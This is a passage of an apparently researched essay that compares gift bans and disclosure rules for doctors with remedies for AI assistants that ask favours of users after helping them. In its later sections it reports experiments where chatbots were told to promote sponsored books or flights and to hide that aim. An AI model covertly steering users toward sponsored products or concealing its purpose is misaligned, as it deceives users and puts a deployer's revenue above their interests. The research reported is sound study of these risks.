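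Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added. Disclosure therefore left the estimators with less money and the advisers with more.

Lexchin describes two explanations for why disclosure can make advice more biased. In strategic exaggeration, the adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and overstates it to compensate. In moral licensing, the adviser feels freer to act on the conflict after being honest about it. A doctor might think that once he has told patients who pays him, it is up to them what they do with that information.

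Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments, three with medical scenarios and one in the field with real money at stake. Once a doctor has mentioned a payment from a drug's maker, a patient who turns the drug down may seem to be accusing the doctor of dishonesty. Patients can therefore feel more pressure to accept the advice even as they trust it less. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that this pressure weakens if someone other than the adviser makes the disclosure, or if people can decide in private or change their minds later.

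These results are stronger evidence against face-to-face disclosure by a doctor than against a public database, because Open Payments is an outside source that a patient can read at home without the doctor knowing. The coin experiment also differs from medical practice in that its advisers could not turn down the conflict of interest, had no professional code and would never meet the estimator again.

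Later experiments changed some of these conditions. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers refuse the conflicting incentive, and more of them refused when they would have to disclose it. This fits the payment records, in which doctors with small payments dropped out once the public could see the payments. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that having to disclose a conflict made advice less biased where there was a strong norm of putting the client first, because it reminded advisers of this duty. Without such a norm, disclosure could make advice more biased.

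Medicine has that norm, so a doctor who must mention a payment may well become more careful. The effect probably depends on how the disclosure is made. Lexchin notes that speakers at medical conferences show the slide listing their interests for a median of two seconds, which is unlikely to be long enough to remind anyone of their duties.

At the annual meeting of American eye doctors, the share of participants who declared industry ties rose between 2008 and 2015 as the rules became stricter. Lexchin takes this as a sign that disclosure may have made such ties feel more acceptable, an effect known as moral licensing. But stricter rules would also lead people to declare ties they already had, so the rise is weak evidence for that effect.

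### Researchers and prosecutors

*Deciphering the Sunshine Act*, a law article, argues that the act's greatest potential lies in how regulators, watchdogs and lawyers can use the data, rather than in the decisions of individual patients or doctors. Research on doctors' lunches supports this view, since much of it depends on Open Payments data.

Researchers can also use the data to check doctors' own declarations of financial conflicts. Lexchin describes a study of 270 American doctors who had helped write clinical guidelines published in 2020. Of these, 101 (37%) had declared no conflict even though industry had paid them. Without the data, readers of the guidelines would have had no practical way to find this out. In another study, 55 of 92 American doctors (60%) who worked on the latest edition of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual had received payments.

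Prosecutors more often use the records as supporting evidence than to start a case. In 2020, the device company Medtronic agreed to pay $8.1 million to settle allegations that it had won a South Dakota neurosurgeon's business by holding more than a hundred events at a restaurant the surgeon owned. It paid another $1.1 million over claims that it had not properly reported payments to Open Payments. The surgeon's colleagues had brought the case to the government's attention. The database had not exposed the scheme because Medtronic had allegedly left the payments out. The reporting duty still helped prosecutors, because they could establish a reporting violation without showing what the meals were meant to achieve.

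Anyone can download the records, so a drug company can also see which doctors accept money from its rivals and how much they get. This might be one reason payments to heavy prescribers may have risen after publication, though Guo and colleagues' results don't establish this explanation.

### What disclosure did and did not fix

Disclosure mainly made payments to doctors, and their effects, easier to detect. Researchers once had mostly surveys and suspicion, but they now have good evidence that payments affect prescribing. Journals and hospitals can also check doctors' own declarations against company reports. But this protects patients only if somebody acts on the findings, and the law still allows companies to pay doctors.

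Disclosure was a modest deterrent. It discouraged some doctors from accepting small gifts and probably reduced brand-name prescribing by a few per cent, provided the reports were public. It did little to reduce large payments and may have increased some. It has largely failed as a tool for patients, and the letters experiment suggests that poor publicity is not the only reason. It could improve or worsen the behaviour of advisers who declare their own conflicts. The danger is greatest when advisers can't avoid the conflict and have no strong duty to the client, and when the client has to respond in front of them.

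Disclosure does not remove the indebtedness a doctor feels after accepting a gift. Any debt the doctor feels is to the representative who brought lunch, and telling the patient about the lunch does not repay it. In the Munich experiment, decision makers who knew that their clients would see the gift still favoured the giver. Disclosure can prevent a debt only if it leads the doctor to refuse the gift.

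## What bans and limits on gifts achieved in medicine

Unlike disclosure, a ban forbids doctors to accept gifts, so it can work even if no patient ever looks at a disclosure database. Some American states, hospitals and medical schools have banned gifts, while others have capped their value or restricted company representatives' access to doctors. A gentler approach is to send independent educators who give doctors the information that companies would otherwise supply.

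The share of American medical schools that prohibited all industry gifts and company-funded meals on site rose from 13% in 2008 to 53% in 2011–12, according to American Medical News (2013).

Vermont has one of the strictest state laws. Since 2009 it has banned makers of drugs and medical devices from giving health care providers any gift, including a meal. The current text, published by the Vermont Legislature, sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per gift. It allows free samples for patients, device loans of up to 120 days, and coffee and snacks at a conference booth. The state enforces the ban, and one manufacturer paid $36,000 over six meals, as Vermont Public reported in *VT AG Settlement With 25 Companies Over Drugs* (2013).

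### Teaching hospitals that restricted representatives

The best evidence on such rules comes from *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017). The study followed 2,126 doctors in five states who worked at 19 academic medical centres that restricted detailing between 2006 and 2012. It compared the change in their prescribing with the change among 24,593 similar doctors who had no such rules. The data covered 16.1 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

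Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had a 19.3% share of prescriptions in its class. That share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a drop of 8.7%. The average unpromoted drug gained 0.84 points. I.M. Matters' *Restrictions on drug detailing may lead to less prescribing* (2017) shows that promoted drugs for insomnia, acid reflux and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) each lost more than 5 points, while those for depression, high blood pressure and cholesterol lost between 0.84 and 2.32. It shows no significant change for diabetes drugs or antipsychotics.

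The details of a centre's policy seem to have mattered. Eleven centres restricted gifts, limited representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven, but at only one of the eight centres that lacked one or more of these measures. If the type of policy made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The stricter centres may have differed in other ways, though. For example, they may have had more doctors in the data, which would make a change easier to detect.

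Stanford adopted its rules early but had no significant change in prescribing. The news organisation ProPublica had found in 2010 that Stanford was not enforcing them, according to WGBH's *Doctors Prescribe More Generics When Drug Reps Are Kept at Bay* (2017). Lexchin reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' policies.

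These results also bear on whether doctors respond to the gifts or to the sales pitch. No centre kept representatives out completely, and the most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts. In Rea's *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (2017), Larkin argues that because doctors switched to cheaper drugs while the sales visits continued, the gifts may be an important influence. But most of the centres where prescribing changed had restricted access as well as gifts, and banning free lunches may also shorten the visits.

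The centres chose their own policies, so Larkin accepts that the study can't prove the restrictions caused the change. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review, overstates the same result by calling it a direct causal link.

### Doctors who trained under gift restrictions

A gift ban at medical school might influence doctors long after they leave. *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) studied graduates of 14 schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. Many of these schools had acted because of state laws or military rules. The study examined prescriptions from 2008 and 2009 for three new but not groundbreaking drugs: Vyvanse for ADHD, the antipsychotic Invega and the antidepressant Pristiq.

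They compared doctors who had studied under a policy with doctors who had graduated from the same schools before it existed. Vyvanse made up 5.9% of stimulant prescriptions in the first group and 7.4% in the second. At schools that adopted a policy only in 2008, its share was 9.1% among the later graduates and 8.3% among the earlier ones. The policy's apparent effect is the difference between the two changes:

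$$(5.9 - 7.4) - (9.1 - 8.3) = -2.3 \text{ points}$$

After adjusting for specialty, patients' insurance and other factors, King and colleagues estimated that the policies cut the odds of choosing Vyvanse by 56% and Invega by 75%. They found no significant effect for Pristiq. The unadjusted shares for Vyvanse imply that the odds fell by only about 29%, so the 56% estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. The Invega estimate is imprecise because only 102 doctors in the study prescribed the drug.

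Doctors who had spent longer under a policy chose Vyvanse even less often, which makes a real effect more likely. But the absence of felt indebtedness can't fully explain the effect, because by 2008 these doctors had left medical school and many could presumably accept lunches from representatives. The schools may have taught them to distrust representatives or turn down gifts. King and colleagues could not separate the effect of the rules from that of any teaching that came with them.

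### States that banned gifts

King and Bearman (2017), in *Gifts and influence*, compared prescribing across states for the same three drugs and a fourth, the antidepressant Cymbalta, during each drug's first year on the market. They used 189 million prescriptions written between 2005 and 2009. In states they classed as banning gifts, the odds that a doctor prescribed one of the new drugs in a given month were 39–83% lower than in states without any rules. They were 29–37% lower in states that limited gifts, and 6–25% lower in places where companies had to report gifts but the public could not easily see the reports.

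The "ban" in this comparison was mostly a limit. Only Minnesota and Vermont were in the ban group, and Vermont did not ban gifts until 2009, near the end of the main data. Minnesota's 1993 law prohibits gifts from one company that total $50 or more in a year, so a doctor there could still accept a couple of cheap lunches from each company.

States that regulate gifts may also have had more cautious doctors to begin with. Research on Maine and West Virginia found that confidential reporting had hardly any effect on prescribing, yet doctors in states with confidential reporting were also slower to adopt the new drugs in this study. Some of the larger differences in Minnesota and California may therefore have existed before the laws.

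King and Bearman tested whether political climate explained the results by looking at Colorado, whose legislature passed a disclosure law in 2006 that the governor vetoed. If it did, Colorado's doctors should also have prescribed less of the new drugs. They did not prescribe significantly less of any of the four, and they prescribed more Invega. This is some evidence against the political explanation, but it comes from only one state.

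Vermont provides a more direct test, because King and Bearman had data on antipsychotic prescribing from before and after its full ban. Prescribing of Invega fell by half after the ban and did not recover. If the ban caused the whole drop, it worked far better than disclosure, but prescribing of a single drug in a small state could have fallen for other reasons.

Massachusetts combined gift restrictions with public disclosure, so researchers can't attribute the fall in brand-name prescribing there to either policy alone. The state relaxed its rules in 2012, letting companies buy doctors "modest meals" at restaurants during educational presentations.

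### How small a gift has to be

Most rules allow small gifts, but they define "small" differently. The code of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the industry's trade association, prohibits entertainment and sports tickets. According to King and Bearman, it allows educational items worth up to $100 each and meals that accompany an educational presentation. The New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs notes that the code requires only that meals be "modest by regional standards".

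New Jersey Administrative Code's *Limitations on and Obligations Associated with Prescriber Acceptance of Compensation* (2018) bars prescribers from accepting pens, notepads and mugs with a company logo, and originally limited meals to $15 per prescriber. By 2024, the meal limits had risen with food prices to $19 for breakfast or lunch and $40 for dinner, according to the New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs.

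Massachusetts considered and rejected a dollar limit on meals in 2012. It defines a modest meal as one that, by local standards, a practitioner might buy when paying for their own dinner. Consumer advocates called this vague and unenforceable. The state health official Madeleine Biondolillo replied in her memo *Request to Promulgate Final Amendments to 105 CMR 970.000* (2012) that a limit tends to become the average, so one high enough for expensive areas could encourage companies to spend more in cheaper ones.

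Both approaches assume that a cheap enough meal does not influence the doctor. The research on $20 lunches and the Munich experiment both cast doubt on this. A limit on the price of each meal, like New Jersey's, also doesn't restrict how many meals a doctor accepts. Minnesota's limit on the yearly total handles this better.

Limits on the value of gifts may still help by ending expensive dinners, but King and Bearman's figures are weak evidence for this. In their study, the odds of prescribing a new drug were about a third lower in California and Nevada, which made the PhRMA code compulsory. PhRMA's members had already agreed to follow the code in other states, so making it compulsory should not have changed their behaviour that much. Something else about California is a more likely explanation for much of the gap.

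Regulators can also control what representatives tell doctors. In 2004, France adopted a charter that required representatives to provide approved product information. Brax and colleagues cite a report in which the French health authority found the charter ineffective and hard to supervise.

### Would doctors miss useful drugs?

Opponents of bans argue that drug representatives tell busy doctors about new treatments. Colette DeJong, who led the best-known study of meals that drug companies buy for doctors, and Adams Dudley warn in an editorial that restricting contact with representatives is risky unless something replaces the education about new drugs. *Physician Prescribing Changed Following Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing* (Psychiatric News, 2017) quotes their editorial.

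New drugs seem to spread more slowly under restrictions. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, reports lower and slower uptake in organisations and areas that limited sales visits by drug representatives or regulated marketing. Some prescribers in the studies it covers named representatives as a main source of information about new medicines. Whether slower uptake harms patients depends on the drug.

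King and Bearman judged that Vyvanse and Cymbalta had some advantages over older drugs, while Pristiq and Invega had little or none. This allows a rough test of whether bans blocked only useless drugs. If they did, Vyvanse and Cymbalta should have spread normally, but in the "ban" states the odds were 48% lower for Vyvanse and 39% lower for Cymbalta, compared with 40% lower for Invega and 83% lower for Pristiq.

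Colleagues may have made up for some of this. King and Bearman counted doctors as peers if they worked in the same area and specialty and had graduated from the same medical school in the same year. Their model predicts 5.2 Cymbalta prescriptions a year for a doctor in a "ban" state whose peers did not prescribe it and 10.2 for one whose peers prescribed it heavily, compared with 9 for a doctor in an unregulated state without such peers. Predicted Vyvanse prescriptions in ban states also rose with peer prescribing but stayed below the unregulated level, and peers made no meaningful difference for Pristiq or Invega. This suggests that doctors pass on news of useful drugs without a company's help. But only about 8% of prescribers had a peer by this definition, and none of the four drugs was a breakthrough, so the result is weak evidence of how a ban would affect the use of a life-saving treatment.

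Company payments did not bring doctors' prescribing of blood thinners closer to guidelines, so doctors may not lose as much useful information under a ban as its opponents fear. Some of that information could come instead from academic detailing, in which an independent educator, often a pharmacist, visits doctors to discuss evidence from non-commercial sources. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, a systematic review, explains that the developers of academic detailing borrowed the one-to-one format from drug companies because advice tailored to what a doctor already knows and believes is more likely to change that doctor's behaviour.

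*Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* describes a trial that randomly assigned 435 doctors to receive either visits from clinical pharmacists or written materials. The visits significantly changed what the doctors prescribed, and doctors who had more visits changed more. The second finding is weaker because doctors who agree to extra visits may already be more willing to change. The trial does not show that such educators could keep doctors as well informed about new drugs as company representatives do. It does make it more likely that part of the effect of company visits comes from the conversation rather than the lunch.

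### Speaking fees and lost dinners

Another objection is that companies will pay doctors in other ways. A company that can't buy lunch for fifty doctors might hire one of them to give talks. Something like this seems to have happened under disclosure rules, when consulting payments rose as payments for meals fell.

New Jersey limits prescribers to $10,000 a year from all drug companies combined for promotional talks, advisory boards and consulting. The cap excludes research payments, royalties and fees for speaking at educational events, so companies can still pay a prescriber more than $10,000 a year by using those categories.

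In Vermont, companies' spending outside research fell from about $2.9 million in 2011 to $1.2 million in 2012, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Vermont Gift Ban Tamps Down Pharma's Non-research Spending* (2013). One would not expect this drop if companies had replaced every lunch with a fee. But it is weak evidence about substitution, because the ban was already two years old by 2011 and the state had changed its reporting rules in the meantime.

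Restaurants' complaints about lost business did the most to change Massachusetts's ban on industry gifts. The state's House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for repeal in both 2011 and 2012, as RAPS reported in *Massachusetts Loosens Ban on Industry Gifts* (2012). The restaurant association and Boston's convention bureau put the lost revenue in the millions, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. But generics cost 80–85% less than brand-name drugs on average, so even a small shift toward prescribing them could save patients and insurers far more than restaurants lose.

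### Bans and disclosure compared

| Measure | Estimated effect on prescribing | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Brand-name drugs down about 4% in Massachusetts; new prescriptions for branded statins down 7% under the federal act | Moderate |
| Restrictions at teaching hospitals | Promoted drugs' market share down 8.7% | Moderate |
| Gift restrictions at medical schools | Odds of choosing a new drug down 56% and 75% for two drugs, no clear effect for a third | Low |
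| State gift "bans" | Odds of prescribing a new drug down 39–83% | Low |
| State gift limits | Odds of prescribing a new drug down 29–37% | Low |

The 8.7% drop at teaching hospitals is about twice the 4% drop in Massachusetts, but it covers only promoted drugs, at hospitals that had chosen to restrict detailing. The Massachusetts figure covers all brand-name drugs and includes doctors who had never accepted a gift, which would make any effect look smaller. Restrictions that hospitals enforce probably do more than disclosure, though nobody has compared the two directly in similar groups of doctors.

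## Disclosure and other remedies for AI systems

A hospital can ban free lunches from drug companies without depriving its patients of anything. An AI assistant's favours are usually the help that users came for, so banning favours would remove the reason to use it. Remedies for AI have to change something else, such as what users know, when they are asked for something, who asks them, or who pays for the service.

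Disclosure changes only what users know. After the assistant has sorted the baker's invoices, its deployer could disclose four facts, which bear on felt indebtedness in different ways:

- The assistant is an AI. Americans in the trust game returned an AI's favour less than half as often as a person's, so this could weaken a sense of debt. But it would only affect users who thought they were dealing with a person.
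- A recommendation is sponsored. This gives the baker a reason to doubt the recommendation, but has no bearing on what the baker might owe for the invoices.
- Advertisers pay for the free plan. This could change the debt itself, because users may then see the service as a trade, but it could also give them a sponsor to feel grateful to.
- The request serves the deployer. This probably leaves the debt in place. The students in Munich saw through the producers' motive and still favoured them.

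A deployer could address the debt more directly by telling users that their plan includes the help and that they owe nothing for it. This would be easy to do but might not always work, just as guests still bring wine after their hosts tell them not to bring anything.

Researchers have mostly tested labels that disclose AI or sponsorship, without varying whether the chatbot had first done the user a favour. Their results show how disclosure affects persuasion, but it may affect a user's sense of debt differently.

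### Disclosing that the speaker is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), which rules out a large reduction. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

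Earlier findings were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. But people can call an argument weak and still be swayed by it, so the change in views that Gallegos and colleagues measured matters more here.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw an "AI-generated" card and a banner, and a third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim.

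The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with an AI label, and only 6.3 points when people could see its instructions. The label probably didn't reduce the effect because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

The fuller disclosure worked better, but it revealed the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy together. The secrecy may explain much of the effect, since people generally dislike learning that a chatbot was told to deceive them. An honest company that disclosed only that it wanted users to subscribe might see a smaller effect.

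It is also unclear whether such a disclosure would help someone who feels indebted. In this experiment, people who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. Arguing back is a good defence against a bad argument, but a request to return a favour may not contain an argument. Colder feelings toward the chatbot could still reduce compliance that comes from liking or gratitude.

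People who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health department that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction if it disclosed the chatbot's instructions.

### Labels on sponsored answers

Ordinary users now encounter sponsorship in AI products. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by October they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* also lists ads in AI products from Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

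The largest experiment on this kind of disclosure is reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 American readers chose an e-book from a catalogue of real titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

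| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

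The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion gets a score of zero.

The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which is not significant. The standard errors imply a range from a drop of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help somewhat, but even the largest drop in that range would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place. (The versions with and without labels ran two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less secure.)

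Labels may have done little because people had no strong reason to resist. The sponsored books were as good as the rest on average, and people who had picked a book under persuasion were about as likely as others to keep it instead of taking a dollar. The chatbot also continued to praise sponsored books and add caveats to the others when labels were shown, and the caveats predicted people's choices better than the praise did. When people learned afterwards what the chatbot had been doing, the share who wanted to keep the book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether or not they had seen labels.

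The neutral chatbot helped people find a book and listed the sponsored ones first, but they chose those hardly more often than with a search engine. Help alone produced little loyalty here, but this is a weak test of reciprocity because nobody had told people that choosing a sponsored book would benefit the chatbot or its maker.

Users can also protect themselves by giving the model a short instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that most leading models, when nudged by an operator, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. Across ten open models, the best of four user instructions reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, and it eliminated them in two OpenAI models. This defence depends on users suspecting a problem, and it doesn't address requests that come from the app.

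*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a small survey of 48 people. Their most common worry was about trust and objectivity, including hidden ads, and they would accept ads only if they were clearly disclosed. This preference is a good reason to require labels even if they change few decisions, because users are entitled to know who is paying.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules on manipulation and transparency. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. It also covers synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties largely unchanged, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus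 on AI*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The European Commission's guidelines on the article are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* predicts that they will shape how national authorities enforce it.

None of these duties requires disclosing the purpose of a request. The baker would have to be told that the assistant is an AI, which the baker surely knows, but not that its maker wants the law defeated. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires sponsors to identify themselves, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it does not govern AI chatbots.

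Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on someone other than the user, so if a system influenced a doctor this way, harm to a patient could count. But a truthful offer made after real help is hardly a manipulative technique, even if the user finds it awkward to refuse. A chatbot that claimed to have given up its evening to help would be deceptive, but if the user only bought a month's subscription they didn't want, the harm is probably not significant.

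European consumer law deals with guilt more directly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. An ordinary "Upgrade now" button is not covered, but a companion app would come close to breaking this rule if it said its character would lose its place unless the user subscribed.

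The planned Digital Fairness Act might go further. The European Parliament's publication *Digital Fairness Act* lists deceptive or addictive design and personalised practices that exploit vulnerabilities among the problems motivating the act. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, said he would propose the act before the end of 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026). The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act will not protect users soon.

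In the United States, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide and to give some reminders that the companion is not human. They exempt many tools for customer service and work, probably including the baker's assistant. Neither law was written to address returned favours, and a polite request after real help appears to be legal under both, as it is under the AI Act.

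### What developers promise

Some companies' own rules come closer to the baker's case than the law does. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, forbids a model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal of its own. Neither users nor outside developers can override this rule. In one example, a user on the free plan is short of money and needs only quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should explain both plans and add that the free one may be enough, and should not tell the user to upgrade. The document also forbids models to pursue their own agenda by psychologically manipulating users, or to form relationships that weaken users' ties with other people.

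OpenAI is fairly open about the gaps in these rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, so it would not cover an upgrade offer that the app places below a finished tax form. The company also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Other businesses that build on the models have more freedom. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a shop tells the assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and the assistant rightly does so.

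OpenAI listed no changes to the rules on revenue or manipulation in the August 2026 version of the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These resemble the hints that kept people talking longest in the experiment on companion apps, so a company can apparently remove such hooks when it chooses to.

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good values over strict rules, but accepts clear rules where judgement may not be robust enough. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and to encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document. Selling seems a good candidate for a strict rule, because the company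 that trains the model's judgement also profits from the sale.

OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers. It also labels ads and tries to keep them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If OpenAI keeps these promises, it avoids the most powerful method in the e-book experiment, in which the chatbot itself made the case for sponsored products. But the company planned to test its new visual ads first while ChatGPT was generating an image for the user, so the user would see the ad while the chatbot was doing them a favour.

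In March 2026, OpenAI said that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads. Neither finding shows that users' decisions were unaffected. Readers in the e-book experiment were satisfied with chatbots that were steering them.

### Rules modelled on gift bans

The mildest rule would stop an assistant from mentioning its past help when it asks for something. A deployer would lose little, since in the companion experiment begging was the least effective way to keep users. The main drawback is that the rule could make the assistant less clear about what it has done. A baker needs to know that the assistant sorted 400 invoices and could not find nine of them, so the rule should let the assistant report its work and forbid only using that work as a reason to agree. The rule would not remove a debt that the baker already feels.

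A stricter rule would ban requests on the deployer's behalf during a task and for some time afterwards. Better evidence supports this rule, because the effect of a favour fades with time. The hospital donations suggest that the effect of a big favour fades slowly, so a delay of a day or two might remove only part of it. Nobody has measured how quickly users' sense of debt to a chatbot fades.

Waiting also has drawbacks. A user who runs out of messages halfway through a tax return wants to hear about the paid plan immediately, and a later offer may be just another unwanted email. Some requests are necessary for the task, such as asking to search a shop's email for missing invoices. A workable rule would exempt these requests from the delay, along with answers to users' questions about plans. But companies would then be tempted to describe every request as necessary, much as drug companies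 may have relabelled speaking fees as consulting.

A deployer could instead have a separate agent, with its own name, make sales and data requests. The two-computer experiment by Fogg and Nass is the best direct support for this remedy, although it was small and later attempts to find similar effects mostly failed. Salvi and colleagues similarly call for separating recommendations from commercial aims, but their reason is that labels did not stop persuasion.

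The separate agent would know less about what the user needs, so it might recommend the wrong plan. Passing it the whole conversation would fix that but reduce the user's privacy. A separate agent also wouldn't help users who feel indebted to the company itself. A plain notice in the company's name would be simpler and should feel less personal than a request from the assistant.

The strictest rule would ban sponsors with a stake in the outcome from giving free tools to people who decide on behalf of others, such as doctors, purchasing managers and officials. The comparison with medicine is closest here because third parties bear the costs. A limit on the value of each gift would not work well, since a tool that saves an hour a day soon exceeds any reasonable limit.

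Such a ban could do real harm. Clinicians in small practices who rely on OpenEvidence may have no budget for a replacement, and if the tool gives good answers, some patients would be worse off without it. A narrower rule could allow the tool to stay free but prohibit ads for products that its users choose for other people. Hospitals, insurers or public bodies would then have to make up the lost income. Where the deployer wants a contract, as with free assistants for teachers, the school could accept the free offer as an institution and let staff who had not used the assistant decide whether to buy it later. Those staff would know less about the product, but could ask the teachers for a written assessment.

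An AI company that stopped showing ads to ordinary users would lose that ad revenue. In August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the service had more than a billion weekly users. That is about a dollar a year per user, including those who saw no ads. OpenAI could probably have done without that revenue, but the ad business was growing quickly. The company already lets free users turn off ads, but those who do so get fewer daily messages unless they can afford a subscription.

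### When gratitude is fitting

Many people would say these remedies treat a good thing as a problem. Users want the help, and a deployer that gives more help than it has to is behaving well. A rule against generous free plans would hurt people with little money first. Even a rule against well-timed offers could keep some users from buying a product they would have been glad to have.

Gratitude may also be the right response. The assistant might have no intentions to be grateful for, but the people who built it and chose to offer it for free do. If the baker subscribes partly because the company was generous, and can afford it, it is hard to say who has been harmed. People tip waiters and buy from musicians who let them listen for free, and few want protection from doing so. Some of the compliance that follows a favour in experiments could come from gratitude, since several studies found that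 it explained people's behaviour better than obligation did.

This objection is strong against restricting the help an AI system gives, but weaker against restricting requests for something in return. A grateful baker can thank the company, recommend it or pay for it without being asked. The deployer has no special right to choose how the baker returns the favor, and particularly not to choose a letter to parliament. The objection is weakest when someone other than the user pays for the favor, because a doctor's gratitude for a free assistant does not justify prescribing a patient a more expensive drug.

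Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by The Verge Today (2026), argues that companies can keep these tools accessible and avoid manipulating users as consumers. Rules on the wording and timing of requests come closest to achieving both, because they preserve free access and are easy to reverse if unnecessary. Deployers could test them now by delaying upgrade offers for a random half of users and checking a few months later which half was happier with its purchases.
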